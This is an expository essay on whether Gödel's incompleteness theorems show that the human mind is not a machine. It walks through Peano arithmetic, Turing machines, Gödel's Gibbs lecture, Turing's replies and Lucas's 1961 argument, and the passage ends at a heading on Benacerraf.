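# What mathematical ability shows about how human minds work

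## The question, and the logic of the 1930s that raised it

Philosophers, logicians and psychologists have long treated mathematical ability, from a child's sums to research proofs, as evidence about how the human mind works. It is useful evidence because its results are definite. An answer to 17 × 24 is right or wrong, and a proof either holds or has a gap, so an observer can describe exactly what a person has achieved without knowing how they did it. Working out the mental process is harder. One much-discussed proposal is that the person was computing, meaning that they were following rules a program could also follow. In the 1930s the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved theorems about what such rules can and cannot achieve, and people have argued ever since about whether those theorems count against the proposal.

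That argument often treats two claims as one. The first is that no program could match the output of human mathematics, because for any program, people will be able to prove something that it never produces. The second is that people do not arrive at their mathematics by computing. The first claim would imply the second, because if no program could match the output, people could not be producing it by running one. But the second could be true even if the first were false, since a program might produce every theorem that people can prove while people reach those theorems in a different way.

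Two systems have output equivalence when they give the same answers to the same questions. They have process equivalence when they reach those answers by the same steps on the same kind of internal representations. One person might work out 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, while another subtracts 17 from 17 × 25. Both get 408, but by different mechanisms. In this report, "mechanism" always means the inner process that produces a result.

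Claims about output must also specify whose output they mean, and under what conditions. Competence is what a system can do in principle, while performance is what it does on a given occasion, with its limits and slips. Anyone who understands long multiplication has the competence to multiply two fifty-digit numbers, but most people would make a mistake on the way. The claim that no program could match human mathematics has to concern competence, because it is trivially false of performance. A person proves only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and a program could store the list and print it. The debate is therefore about an idealised mathematician, a human mind without limits of time, memory or attention, and usually without errors.

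Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, asks whether the mathematical output of such a mind could coincide with that of an idealised machine. He sets aside creativity, moral judgement and falling in love, and warns that a yes would not be an analysis of what it means to mechanise a mind. The mechanist thesis is the claim that some machine could produce exactly the mathematical statements that a human mind can prove. To see what the 1930s contributed to it, one needs to know what the logicians meant by a proof and a machine.

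### Formal systems and Turing machines

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for which a program can check whether any given text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a system for reasoning about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a sign for zero, a sign S for "the next number after", signs for addition and multiplication, and logical words such as "not", "if" and "for every number". A handful of axioms fix how the signs behave. For example, zero is not the next number after any number. The axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), and they are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. In PA, 1 is written S(0) and 2 is written S(S(0)). The second addition axiom gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), and the first gives S(0) + 0 = S(0), so the sum is S(S(0)).

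PA also has axioms of induction, each of which covers one property. If zero has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many. This is not a problem, because checking whether a given sentence is one of these axioms is still a mechanical task, as Panu Raatikainen explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. A system "proves" a statement when some proof within the system ends with it, and the statement is then called a theorem of the system.

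Turing (1936) gave the word "mechanical" its first exact meaning in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. His machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or carrying one symbol. It scans one square at a time. The current state and the scanned symbol determine its next move, which can include writing or erasing a symbol, shifting one square left or right, and changing state. A Turing machine is thus a model of a program with unlimited time and tape.

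Turing's first example is a machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on endlessly, and he gave two tables of instructions for it. In one, the machine cycles through four states (print 0 and shift, shift, print 1 and shift, shift), and its moves never depend on what is already on the tape. In the other, it has only one state, and its moves depend entirely on the tape. After printing a first 0 on the blank tape, it moves two squares on from each 0 and prints 1, and two squares on from each 1 and prints 0. Both machines print the same sequence, but the first machine's place in it is recorded in its internal state and the second's is recorded on the tape. This is about the smallest possible case of output equivalence without process equivalence, but the point is quite general. Turing gave every machine a description number, and observed that each number corresponds to at most one sequence, whereas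 adding irrelevant lines to a table gives a new number for the same sequence.

Formal systems and Turing machines correspond exactly. For any formal system, a machine can run through all possible texts in order, check whether each is a proof, and print the last line of each one that is. It eventually prints every theorem and nothing else. Turing described such a machine for the logical calculus of his day, treating each proof as a series of yes-or-no choices so that the machine could carry out proof 1, proof 2 and so on. Conversely, if a machine prints statements, a step-by-step record of its run up to the printing of a given statement can serve as a proof of that statement, because a program can check the record. (Formal systems normally include the rules of logic, so the machine's list has to contain whatever follows logically from it.) A question about what some machine could print is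 therefore also a question about what some formal system could prove, so theorems about formal systems bear on the mechanist thesis.

A machine that prints every theorem does not necessarily give us a way to decide whether a given statement is a theorem. It will eventually print any statement that has a proof, but if a statement has none, the machine keeps running, and an observer cannot tell from the wait alone that the statement will never appear. If the system proved or refuted every statement, the observer could wait for either the statement or its negation. Gödel showed that no consistent formal system proves or refutes every statement of arithmetic.

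### The first incompleteness theorem

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. Gödel (1931), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, worked with a system adapted from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, but the same argument works for PA and for stronger systems. Let F be any formal system that includes PA.

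Gödel began by turning formulas into numbers. In the coding used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007), the sign 0 has the number 1, the sign 1 has the number 2, and the equals sign has the number 5. A formula's code is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, each raised to the number of the sign in the matching position. The formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹, or 2,430, and the false formula "0 = 1" becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5², or 12,150. Because a number breaks down into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the formula from its number. A proof is a series of formulas, so the same method can give a whole proof a number. The numbers soon become very large (under Gödel's own scheme, the formula "0 = 0", written out in full, has a code of about a thousand digits), but nobody has to write them down.

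Coding turns facts about proofs into facts about numbers. R. B. Braithwaite, in his introduction to the English translation of Gödel's paper, compared it to Descartes's coordinates, which let geometers prove theorems about points by doing algebra. A program can check whether a text is a proof of a given statement, so whether the number x codes a proof of statement number y is a matter of calculation, like whether x is divisible by y, though the calculation is much longer. Gödel built up to this relation through a chain of forty-five definitions. He showed that, for any particular x and y, his system proves that x codes a proof of statement y if it does, and proves that it does not otherwise. Prov(y) means "some number codes a proof in F of statement number y".

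Gödel then needed a statement about its own code number. He listed, in a fixed order, all the formulas of F that have one blank, such as "__ is even". For any number n, we can ask whether F proves the result of filling the blank in the nth formula with n. The coding lets F's own language express the condition "F does not prove the result of filling the nth formula with n", so this condition is itself a formula on the list, say the qth. Filling its blank with q gives a statement, G, which is true exactly when F does not prove the result of filling the qth formula with q. That result is G itself, so G is true exactly when F does not prove G, and F proves this equivalence. G is the Gödel sentence of F.

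Gödel described G as a proposition that "asserts its own unprovability", and explained in a footnote why this isn't circular. The formula refers to a formula by its place in a list, and it turns out only afterwards, "in some way by accident", that the formula in that place is the same one. Raatikainen is wary of saying that G "asserts" this. F proves only that G and "not Prov(the number of G)" have the same truth value, which is a much weaker claim than that they have the same meaning, but is enough for the argument.

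Suppose that F proves G. Then some number codes the proof, and F can confirm this by calculation, so F proves Prov(the number of G). But F also proves that G is true only if Prov(the number of G) is false, so it proves the negation of Prov(the number of G) too, and F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true, because G is true exactly when F does not prove it.

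Consistency alone does not rule out that F proves the negation of G. F would then prove that a proof of G exists while also refuting each candidate, number by number, and these results would not contradict each other. Gödel excluded this case with an extra assumption. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that a system can neither prove nor refute if it is merely consistent. The first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, is that any consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor refuted.

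"A modest amount" means addition and multiplication together. Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of whole numbers with addition alone is complete, and Tarski's version of Euclidean geometry is complete too. Gödel's original proof covered only his own system and a class of extensions, because in 1931 nobody had a general definition of a formal system. The extension to "any formal system" came later. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, quotes the note that Gödel added to his paper in 1963, in which he credited Turing's work with providing a "precise and unquestionably adequate definition" of a formal system, which allowed the theorems to be stated in full generality.

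G is unprovable in F, but a system with G as an extra axiom proves it in one line. The theorem therefore does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, as many popular accounts take it to mean. In Wolchover's *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (2026), the logician Rachael Alvir points out that Gödel himself stressed this in a footnote. Still, adding axioms cannot remove the incompleteness, since every consistent system that results has an unprovable statement of its own, as long as a program can still recognise the axioms.

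### The second theorem, and the difference between consistent and sound

Arithmetic can also express the statement that F is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is enough to say that F does not prove "0 = 1". In the coding above, this becomes the statement, written Con(F), that no number codes a proof in F of formula number 12,150.

The first half of the previous argument showed that if F is consistent, then F does not prove G. Every step in it is elementary reasoning about numbers and codes, which F can reproduce. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, singles out this reproduction as the essential step: F proves "if Con(F), then G". If F also proved Con(F), it would therefore prove G, which a consistent F does not do. So a consistent F cannot prove Con(F), which is the second incompleteness theorem. Gödel only sketched the reproduction, and meant to give the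 details in a second part of the paper that he never wrote. The first full version, by Hilbert and Bernays in 1939, took some seventy pages. The theorem depends on how Con(F) is worded. Rosser's 1936 argument used an artificial substitute for "provable" that picks out the same theorems if F is consistent, and F can prove its own "consistency" when the statement uses that substitute.

The statement "if Con(F), then G" is the most important one for comparing people and machines. A person who looks at F from outside and sees that G is true has reasoned from the consistency of F to G, and F can make the same inference. F lacks only the premise that it is consistent. If people have an advantage over F here, it is that they know this premise is true.

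Mathematicians sometimes do know that a system is consistent, or have as good a claim to know it as they have to most of mathematics. Raatikainen remarks that they can establish the consistency of many systems by an argument they would ordinarily accept as a proof, though not one available inside the system. Adding Con(PA) to PA as a new axiom gives a stronger system, which proves Con(PA) and, because PA already proves "if Con(PA), then G", also proves PA's Gödel sentence. The enlarged system is still a formal system, since the checking program has only one more axiom to recognise. Both theorems therefore apply to it, and if it is consistent it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding its consistency statement as a further axiom produces another system with the same limitation, and logicians have studied how far such additions can go, even past infinitely many steps. More natural extensions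 have the same limitation. Koellner gives the example of second-order arithmetic, which allows reasoning about sets of numbers as well as numbers. It proves Con(PA) but not its own consistency, which third-order arithmetic proves.

One could also add the opposite axiom, that PA is inconsistent. The resulting system, PA plus the negation of Con(PA), is consistent if PA is. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA could prove Con(PA) by assuming its negation and deriving that contradiction, but the second theorem rules out such a proof. The system is therefore consistent even though its new axiom is false. It proves that some number codes a PA proof of "0 = 1", yet for each particular number (0, 1, 2 and so on) it also proves that this number does not code such a proof. It also proves its own inconsistency, since a contradiction in PA would be a contradiction in any system that contains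 PA.

Logicians call a system sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation are never both true, but PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is consistent and not sound. Checking sums would not reveal that the extension is unsound, because it gives the same correct answer as PA to every particular addition and multiplication. The two systems differ only on statements about all numbers, or about the existence of some number that nobody will ever reach.

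A Gödelian argument is any argument from the incompleteness theorems to the falsity of the mechanist thesis. In the simplest version, someone presents a machine that supposedly prints everything the idealised mathematician can prove. The mathematician constructs the Gödel sentence of the corresponding system, sees that it is true, and so proves something the machine never prints. This works for PA, whose axioms are of only a few kinds and easy to survey. It works much less clearly for a machine with the mathematician's full powers, whose program might be enormous and opaque. The mathematician would have to know that the machine's system is consistent, and couldn't learn this by watching it run, because a contradiction might always appear on the next line. Gödel drew a more guarded conclusion, that one of two alternatives must hold. He and Turing came to different views of what a machine might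 do in mathematics.

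## 1936 to 1951: Turing and Gödel on whether a machine could be a mathematician

When Turing wrote *On Computable Numbers* in 1936, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and he modeled his machine on that person at work. His case for the machine rests on an analysis of how such a person follows rules. It leaves out how people find new rules, which is where he and Gödel both later looked for any difference between a mathematician and a machine.

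### Turing's clerk

Turing imagined the clerk working on squared paper and broke the work down into steps too simple to divide further. The clerk can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only so much at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, and counting the digits takes several steps. Turing allowed the clerk only finitely many "states of mind", for much the same reason as with the symbols. At any moment, the symbols in view and the state of mind determine what happens next. The clerk changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and perhaps enters a new state of mind, all of which a machine can do.

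Turing offered a way to do without the phrase "state of mind", which might seem to refer to something only a person could have. Infostory's *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013) reproduces the passage, in which he supposed that the clerk stops work, goes away and forgets all about it, but leaves a note explaining how to continue. If the clerk does one step at a sitting and then writes the next note, the note and the symbols on the tape completely determine how far the calculation has got, regardless of anything else in the clerk's head.

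Sieg reduces the analysis to two conditions. The clerk can immediately recognise only a fixed number of symbol patterns, and can change only those patterns. If the symbols are also arranged in a line, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation the clerk can. Turing assumed without argument that the two-dimensional layout of ordinary paper was inessential, and Sieg has since extended the result to much more general layouts. But he does not think it proves that Turing machines can carry out every calculation that deserves to be called mechanical.

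The larger restriction is that the clerk only follows instructions. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a human computer as following fixed rules with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". Somebody had to invent long multiplication before a clerk could do it, and the analysis does not describe how that person invented it.

Turing saw this gap in 1936. Some machines go on printing digits for ever, such as one that alternates 0 and 1, while others get stuck. Turing considered the sequence whose nth digit is 1 if n is the description number of a machine that goes on for ever, and 0 otherwise, and he proved that no machine computes it. He added that people might still be able to work out as many of its digits as they liked, though not by one uniform process. After a certain point, "an essentially new method is necessary". *The Mathematical Objection*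 (Copeland, 2008) draws attention to this remark. A machine could store and print any finite stretch of the sequence, but somebody would first have to find out which digits to store.

In his doctoral thesis, Turing wrote that mathematicians use intuition to set down rules of inference that people can see to be valid, and ingenuity to pick out the steps worth taking towards a particular theorem. As Sieg recounts, Turing noted that before Gödel some people had hoped a finite list of rules would make intuition unnecessary. The incompleteness theorems ended that hope, and much of the thesis is about systematic ways of extending a formal system. Around 1940 Turing put the point in terms of machines in a letter to the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman, who leaned towards the view that mathematics is about finding proofs that a machine can check. Turing replied that one need not have a single fixed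 machine in mind, because different machines allow different sets of proofs. Choosing a suitable machine, which requires intuition, can bring what is provable as close as one likes to what is true.

### The mathematical objection

After the war Turing designed electronic computers and began to argue that they could be intelligent. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) describes Turing's lecture of February 1947 as the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. The theorems of the 1930s gave his opponents an obvious reply, which he called the mathematical objection. As he stated it in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, any machine used to determine whether mathematical statements are true, and never allowed a wrong result, will sometimes give no answer, whereas human intelligence seems able to find more and more powerful methods. The logician Emil Post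 had already reached a similar conclusion in 1921.

In 1950 Turing gave an example of a question that a machine cannot answer correctly, which is whether a machine described in the question will ever answer "Yes" to any question. He left out the details, but they are easy to fill in. If M is the machine being questioned, we can build another machine, D, that ignores whatever it is asked, works out how M would respond to "Will D ever answer 'Yes' to any question?", and gives the opposite answer. (D needs a description of itself for this, which a program can contain by a trick much like Gödel's.) If M answers "Yes", D answers "No" to everything, so M is wrong. If M answers "No", D answers "Yes", so M is wrong again. If M never answers, D never answers either, so the correct answer is "No", which M has failed to give.

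A person looking on seems to do better than M. Knowing that M is never wrong, they can infer that M will stay silent, that D will therefore stay silent too, and that the answer is "No". But they need the premise that M is never wrong, just as a person who sees that a Gödel sentence is true needs the premise that the system is consistent.

Turing's short answer to the objection was that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He thought the objection deserved a fuller answer, because the feeling of superiority over the machine is genuine. But he called the triumph "petty" because it is over only one machine. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, he wrote, but other machines might be cleverer still.

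As it stands, this reply does not meet the objection. If one mathematician could take each machine in turn and find a truth that it misses, then no machine would match that mathematician, even if the mathematician could not beat all machines at once. So the reply works only if there are some machines that the mathematician could not beat, and neither Turing nor his opponents had proved whether there are.

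His other replies go further. One is that the theorems limit only machines that never give a wrong answer. Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* has the sentence from the 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." In the 1950 paper Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a breakdown, such as an electrical fault. An error of conclusion is a false statement, which a machine in perfect order can still print. It might print "0 = 1" repeatedly, or it might draw general conclusions from a limited number of cases, a method that is bound to go wrong sometimes. A machine that generalizes in this way follows its program exactly but is not sound, so the theorems do not prevent it from giving right answers to questions that an infallible machine could not answer.

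People make mistakes too, and Turing did not see this as merely a defect. In *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory* (1996), the text of a talk from about 1951, he concedes that any theorem-proving machine will fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could. But he then calls the danger of making mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of the mathematician's power to hit on entirely new methods, and adds that the most reliable people do not usually find really new ones. If he is right, this counts against the usual way of setting up the debate, which assumes an idealised mathematician who can make discoveries without making errors.

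Turing's remaining reply was that machines can learn. In 1947 he said that a mathematician faced with a problem that defeats a given machine would "search around and find new methods of proof". He wanted machines that could do the same by altering their own instructions, until these had changed "out of all recognition". In his 1948 report he called obedience to rules "discipline" and said that intelligence also takes "initiative", which researchers would have to study in people and then try to copy. He added that a person spends some twenty years absorbing other people's techniques and may then add a few, so he thought of the search for new techniques as the work of the human community. In the talk of about 1951 he suggested adding a random element, so that a machine's experiences would not completely determine its behaviour.

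### What Turing's reply was

Scholars disagree about how these remarks fit together. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges thinks Turing changed his mind. In Hodges's account, Turing was open before the war to the idea that in moments of intuition the mind does something no Turing machine can do. He gave up this idea in about 1941, when machines and people following routines were breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, and decided that computation could account for everything brains do. Copeland finds no textual evidence for this change. He cites Peter Hilton, a colleague and close friend of Turing's at the time, who remarked that if Turing's thinking was changing so dramatically, he hid it very well.

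Copeland thinks the letters to Newman already contain the later answer. On that answer, a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage of its development, and it becomes equivalent to a different one when it learns a new method of proof. Showing that the mind is not a given machine would therefore not show that it is ever anything other than a machine. Copeland calls this the multi-machine picture. He credits Gualtiero Piccinini, who wrote about the mathematical objection in 2003, with also noticing it and with stressing the importance of machines that modify their own instructions.

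Copeland also quotes a remark by Gödel that poses a problem for the picture. Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that if each machine in a series improves on the last, and the plan for improving them is mechanical, then a single machine can replace the whole series. He was right, because a program that rewrites itself by fixed rules is still one program, and another machine can run through all its stages and print everything that any of them proves. If every stage is sound, the combined list is also sound, and the incompleteness theorems apply to it.

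So a learner that follows rules can get around the theorems only if it makes mistakes or takes in something from outside that no program could supply. Copeland guesses that Turing would have named randomness as this outside source. Randomness could make the series of machines unpredictable, but it gives no reason to expect the new methods to be sound, and something would still have to sort the good ones from the bad. Sieg reads Turing as holding that each step to a stronger system is non-mechanical and depends on the particular situation, with no general method behind it. The texts seem to fit Copeland's account better than Hodges's, since Turing was still saying around 1951 that a mathematician could answer questions that a given machine could not. But learning alone does not answer the objection, and the reply also needs the point about mistakes.

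### The Gibbs lecture

Gödel's early claim was much bolder than his later one. In a 1939 logic course, he discussed the result that no machine can decide, for every formula of elementary logic, whether it is true by logic alone. He concluded that the human mind "will never be able to be replaced by a machine". This follows only if people can decide every case themselves. Sieg, who quotes the remark, attributes it to Gödel's liking for overly dramatic formulations.

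Gödel's Gibbs lecture, given at Brown University on 26 December 1951, is far more careful. Koellner sets out its argument in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* using three sets of statements. F is the set of theorems of some formal system, K is the set of absolutely provable statements, meaning those the idealised mathematician can prove by any means, and T is the set of true statements. Gödel called T mathematics in the objective sense and K mathematics in the subjective sense. He made three claims about how F, K and T are related, all for formal systems that contain enough arithmetic for the incompleteness theorems to apply.

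The opening claim, which concerns formal systems and truths rather than minds, is that no sound formal system F proves everything in T, the set of mathematical truths. If F is sound, then Con(F), the statement that F is consistent, is true, but by the second incompleteness theorem F cannot prove it.

Gödel next claimed that if it is absolutely provable that F is sound, then F is not all of K. The idealised mathematician who can prove that F is sound can also prove that F is consistent, so Con(F) belongs to K but not to F. Gödel argued that people contradict themselves if they present a set of axioms and rules, say that they perceive all of it to be correct with mathematical certainty, and add that it contains all of mathematics. Their certainty lets them derive a theorem that the system lacks.

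The last claim is Gödel's disjunction, that either no F equals K or some truths are absolutely undecidable. To derive it, suppose the first option is false, so that some system F\* equals K. The idealised mathematician proves only truths, so everything in K is in T, and F\* is therefore sound. By the opening claim, there is a true statement P that F\* does not prove. Since F\* = K, P is not absolutely provable. Its negation is not absolutely provable either, because it is false and K contains no falsehoods. P is therefore an absolutely undecidable truth.

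Both alternatives could be true. The disjunction excludes only the case where a machine matches the idealised mathematician and every truth is within that mathematician's reach. Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and in the 1980s William Reinhardt proved it formally from explicit assumptions about K.

The derivation assumes that K contains only truths. It would still work if K were merely consistent, because Rosser's version of the first theorem would supply a statement that F\* neither proves nor refutes. It would fail if K contained a contradiction, because F\* would then prove every statement. Real mathematicians contradict one another, and sometimes themselves. It is therefore not obvious that the disjunction applies to Turing's mathematician, whose search for new methods also leads to errors.

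### What Gödel left open, and what he believed

Gödel did not claim to have refuted the mechanist thesis. In the lecture, he allowed that a finite rule might produce every axiom that people find evident. But he said that if such a rule exists, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct. This follows from his claim about systems that people can prove sound, since a proof that F\* is sound would put Con(F\*) in K but not in F\*. If the rule exists, the mind would be a machine that cannot fully understand how it works, and it would mistake this inability for having no limits.

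Gödel later made the point more exactly to Wang. If a theorem-proving computer were equivalent to mathematical intuition, either we would not know its exact specification or we would not know that it works correctly. He allowed that people might discover such a machine empirically. They could examine its program, watch it for years, agree with every theorem it printed and become very confident in it without a proof that it would never go wrong.

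Gödel nevertheless believed that no machine matches the mind. His main reason was that he shared the mathematician David Hilbert's optimism that people can in principle answer every precise mathematical question. If Hilbert was right, there are no absolutely undecidable truths, and by the disjunction no machine equals K. As Copeland points out, this optimism is an extra premise that does not follow from the incompleteness theorems.

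Gödel's support for it came largely from set theory, the general theory of collections, in which almost all of mathematics can be formulated. Mathematicians can strengthen its axioms with "axioms of infinity", which assert the existence of larger and larger infinite sets. Gödel thought these additions were not arbitrary, because they only spell out what the concept of a set already contains. In 1947 he suggested that every question of set theory might be decidable from the current axioms together with some true statement about the size of the universe of sets. Stronger systems do settle questions that weaker ones leave open, as second-order arithmetic settles Con(PA), so it is reasonable to expect that people can settle many questions this way. But Gödel himself described a mind that mistakes its limits for boundlessness, which is a reason not to read too much into such progress. A mind equal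 to some machine could also keep strengthening its axioms for a very long time, and might never notice anything it was bound to miss.

Gödel hoped for a proof that did not depend on optimism. Concepts that apply to themselves produce paradoxes, the best known of which concerns truth and arises from sentences such as "This sentence is false." Wang reports Gödel as saying that resolving these paradoxes would give a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Gödel did not think anyone had yet resolved them.

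Gödel also thought that both sides of the disjunction counted against materialism. If no machine matches the mind, he argued, the workings of the mind cannot be reduced to those of the brain, which appears to be a finite machine made of neurons and their connections. He told Wang that the brain is a computing machine connected with a spirit. If instead there are absolutely undecidable truths, he argued, mathematics cannot be purely a human creation, because a creator must know all the properties of what they create. Mathematical facts would have to exist independently of us, at least in part, which is a form of Platonism.

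Neither inference is as secure as the disjunction. The argument about the brain assumes that a physical brain can do no more than a Turing machine, and a materialist could deny that, as Roger Penrose later did. The argument about creation assumes that makers know everything about what they make. Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. More calculation would have prevented that kind of surprise. But someone who writes a machine's table of instructions may also be unable to settle, even with unlimited time, whether the machine will run for ever. Gödel could reply that there is then a fact about the machine that its maker did not put there, which is close to what he meant by Platonism. Many people who think of mathematics as a human invention would accept such facts without thinking that numbers exist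 independently of us.

### A mind that keeps developing

In 1972 Gödel wrote a short note titled "A philosophical error in Turing's work". He took the 1936 paper to argue that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones, and objected that Turing had ignored that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". He argued that people understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and keep acquiring new ones. They have only finitely many terms at each stage, but the number might grow without limit, so a limit on the clerk's states of mind at any one time would not limit what the mind can eventually do. The logician Wilfrid Hodges writes in *Turing's philosophical error?* (1998) that Gödel admired Turing's analysis but spent much of his career looking for gaps in it.

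Gödel's criticism does not apply to the 1936 paper. As Sieg points out, Turing's limit on states of mind applied to a person calculating by rule, who is not supposed to acquire new concepts while doing so. If a clerk had to deepen their understanding of number halfway through a multiplication, the rules would have been incomplete. Turing did not claim in 1936 that all thinking is like this, and in his later work on learning machines he tried to address the kind of development that Gödel accused him of ignoring.

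By 1951, Turing and Gödel agreed that a mathematician grows beyond any particular formal system, but they disagreed about how. Gödel thought this growth might follow a systematic method that people could carry out and machines could not. His leading candidate was the search for stronger axioms of infinity, though he admitted that nobody had yet turned that search into a well-defined procedure and that doing so would take a substantial advance in understanding the basic concepts of mathematics. Turing expected to reproduce the growth in machines that learned from experience and from people, but he had not worked out how they would find a new method of proof.

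## 1956 to 1968: Lucas's argument that no machine is a mind, and Benacerraf's reply

Gödel's Gibbs lecture stayed unpublished for decades, so philosophers in the 1950s learned his theorems mainly from other people's accounts. The most popular was by the philosopher Ernest Nagel and the writer James R. Newman, who explained the proof in *Scientific American* in June 1956 and then in a short book, *Gödel's Proof* (Nagel and Newman, 1958). They pointed out that a calculating machine follows fixed, built-in instructions, which correspond to the rules of a formal system. Any such machine therefore cannot solve some problems about whole numbers, however fast or ingenious it is. They allowed that the brain may have limits of its own, but it seemed to them to follow rules "far more powerful" than those of any machine yet conceived, and they saw "no immediate prospect of replacing the human mind by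 robots."

In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam replied that this was a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple", as Krajewski recounts in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (2020). Suppose a machine has formal system F, with Gödel sentence G. Both F and a person can prove that G is true if F is consistent. The person can outdo the machine only if they also know that F is consistent, and they may have no way of knowing that if F is complicated enough to match a mathematician.

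Nagel and Newman mention in their book, a few pages before the passage about machines, that the system can prove the "if" statement. In 1961 they replied that Putnam had "dogmatically" assumed that a machine equivalent to the mind could construct every conceivable proof of its own consistency. Putnam's objection did not depend on this assumption, only on the fact that nobody had shown that people can prove the consistency of a machine equivalent to them.

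### Lucas's argument

In October 1959, the Oxford philosopher John Lucas read the Oxford Philosophical Society a paper that made a claim about every possible machine, whereas Nagel and Newman had written only about the machines of their day. The published version of his argument, in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas 1961), has five premises.

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system. It has finitely many types of operation and built-in assumptions, and we can write these down as rules and axioms. The statements that the machine can "produce as true" are the theorems of that system.
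2. A machine that models a mind must be able to produce truths of simple arithmetic, because minds can.
3. It must also be consistent, because minds are consistent apart from their mistakes.
4. By the first incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine of this kind never produces its own Gödel sentence.
5. A mind can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this sentence is true.

For every machine, then, there is a truth that a mind can produce but the machine cannot, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

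Lucas compared the argument to a game. The mechanist first names a specific machine, and Lucas points to something that it cannot do and a mind can. The mechanist may then name a better machine, and Lucas looks for something that one cannot do. He needs only some truth that defeats each machine, not a single truth that defeats them all, just as every number has a larger one although no number is larger than all the others. This was his answer to Turing's remark that each such triumph is over only one machine.

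The mechanist might propose a machine that adds its own Gödel sentence as an axiom. Constructing a Gödel sentence is a routine procedure, so the machine can then add the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on forever. Lucas replied that a finite rule generates all these axioms, so the machine with its "Goedelizing operator" still has a single formal system, and that system has a Gödel sentence the machine never adds.

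The mechanist can build in that sentence too, and the contest then continues past infinitely many stages. Logicians number the stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, call the system that combines all of these stage ω, and call the next one ω + 1. The numbering continues through further combinations, and Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no program can name all the stages. Douglas Hofstadter inferred in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that people would eventually be unable to go on either. Lucas answered in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), a retrospect he read at a conference in 1990, that only the mechanist has to invent new names, while the mind just takes the next step, which is always easy. But the step from ω to ω + 1 is easy only for someone who knows that the system at stage ω is consistent, which is the knowledge Putnam said was missing.

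Lucas also considered machines that guess. He allowed a machine to make random choices, perhaps by counting how many radium atoms decay in half a minute, but only between valid steps. This excludes the fallible machines that Turing thought might be intelligent. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a similar machine that adopts unproved propositions and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. One such proposition is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lucas objected that the machine might adopt the negation of its own Gödel sentence, which is false but need never lead to a contradiction. He added that any definite rules for choosing propositions would amount to a new formal system, with a new Gödel sentence.

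That last answer assumes too much. Some programs print statements and later withdraw them, and for such a program there may be no second program that prints only the statements the first never withdraws. Krajewski quotes Putnam's later remark that such programs "are not of the kind to which Gödel's Theorem applies".

### Are people consistent?

Putnam had suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not point to a truth that it fails to prove. Lucas granted that everyone contradicts themselves sometimes, but he called these contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunction of a machine. When people notice a contradiction, they withdraw one side of it, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on affirming both sides and every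 other statement.

Lucas treated human contradictions as what Turing called errors of functioning. Some of them may instead be errors of conclusion, which come from using fruitful but fallible methods. If so, it isn't clear that the consistent system that supposedly remains after removing the mistakes could still do what mathematicians do.

Lucas also imagined a machine with contradictory axioms and a rule that hides the contradictions. Whenever it finds proofs of both a statement and its negation, it rejects the longer proof. He thought this irrational, because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another only to avoid a contradiction. Real people might reason this way, even though an ideal logician would not. Krajewski observes that people often hold contradictory opinions without inferring everything from them, and that some logical systems are designed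 to model this.

Lucas believed that a mind can properly assert its own consistency without formally proving it. He argued that people have to assume they are consistent in order to think at all, and that they can decide to be consistent by resolving to remove any contradiction that turns up. But such a resolution doesn't show that no contradictions remain. Mathematicians of the late nineteenth century also meant to avoid contradictions, but their intuitive principles about sets turned out to be inconsistent, as Lucas mentioned. Even someone entitled to say "I am consistent" would not know from that alone that a particular program, perhaps thousands of pages long, is consistent.

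### Benacerraf's reconstruction

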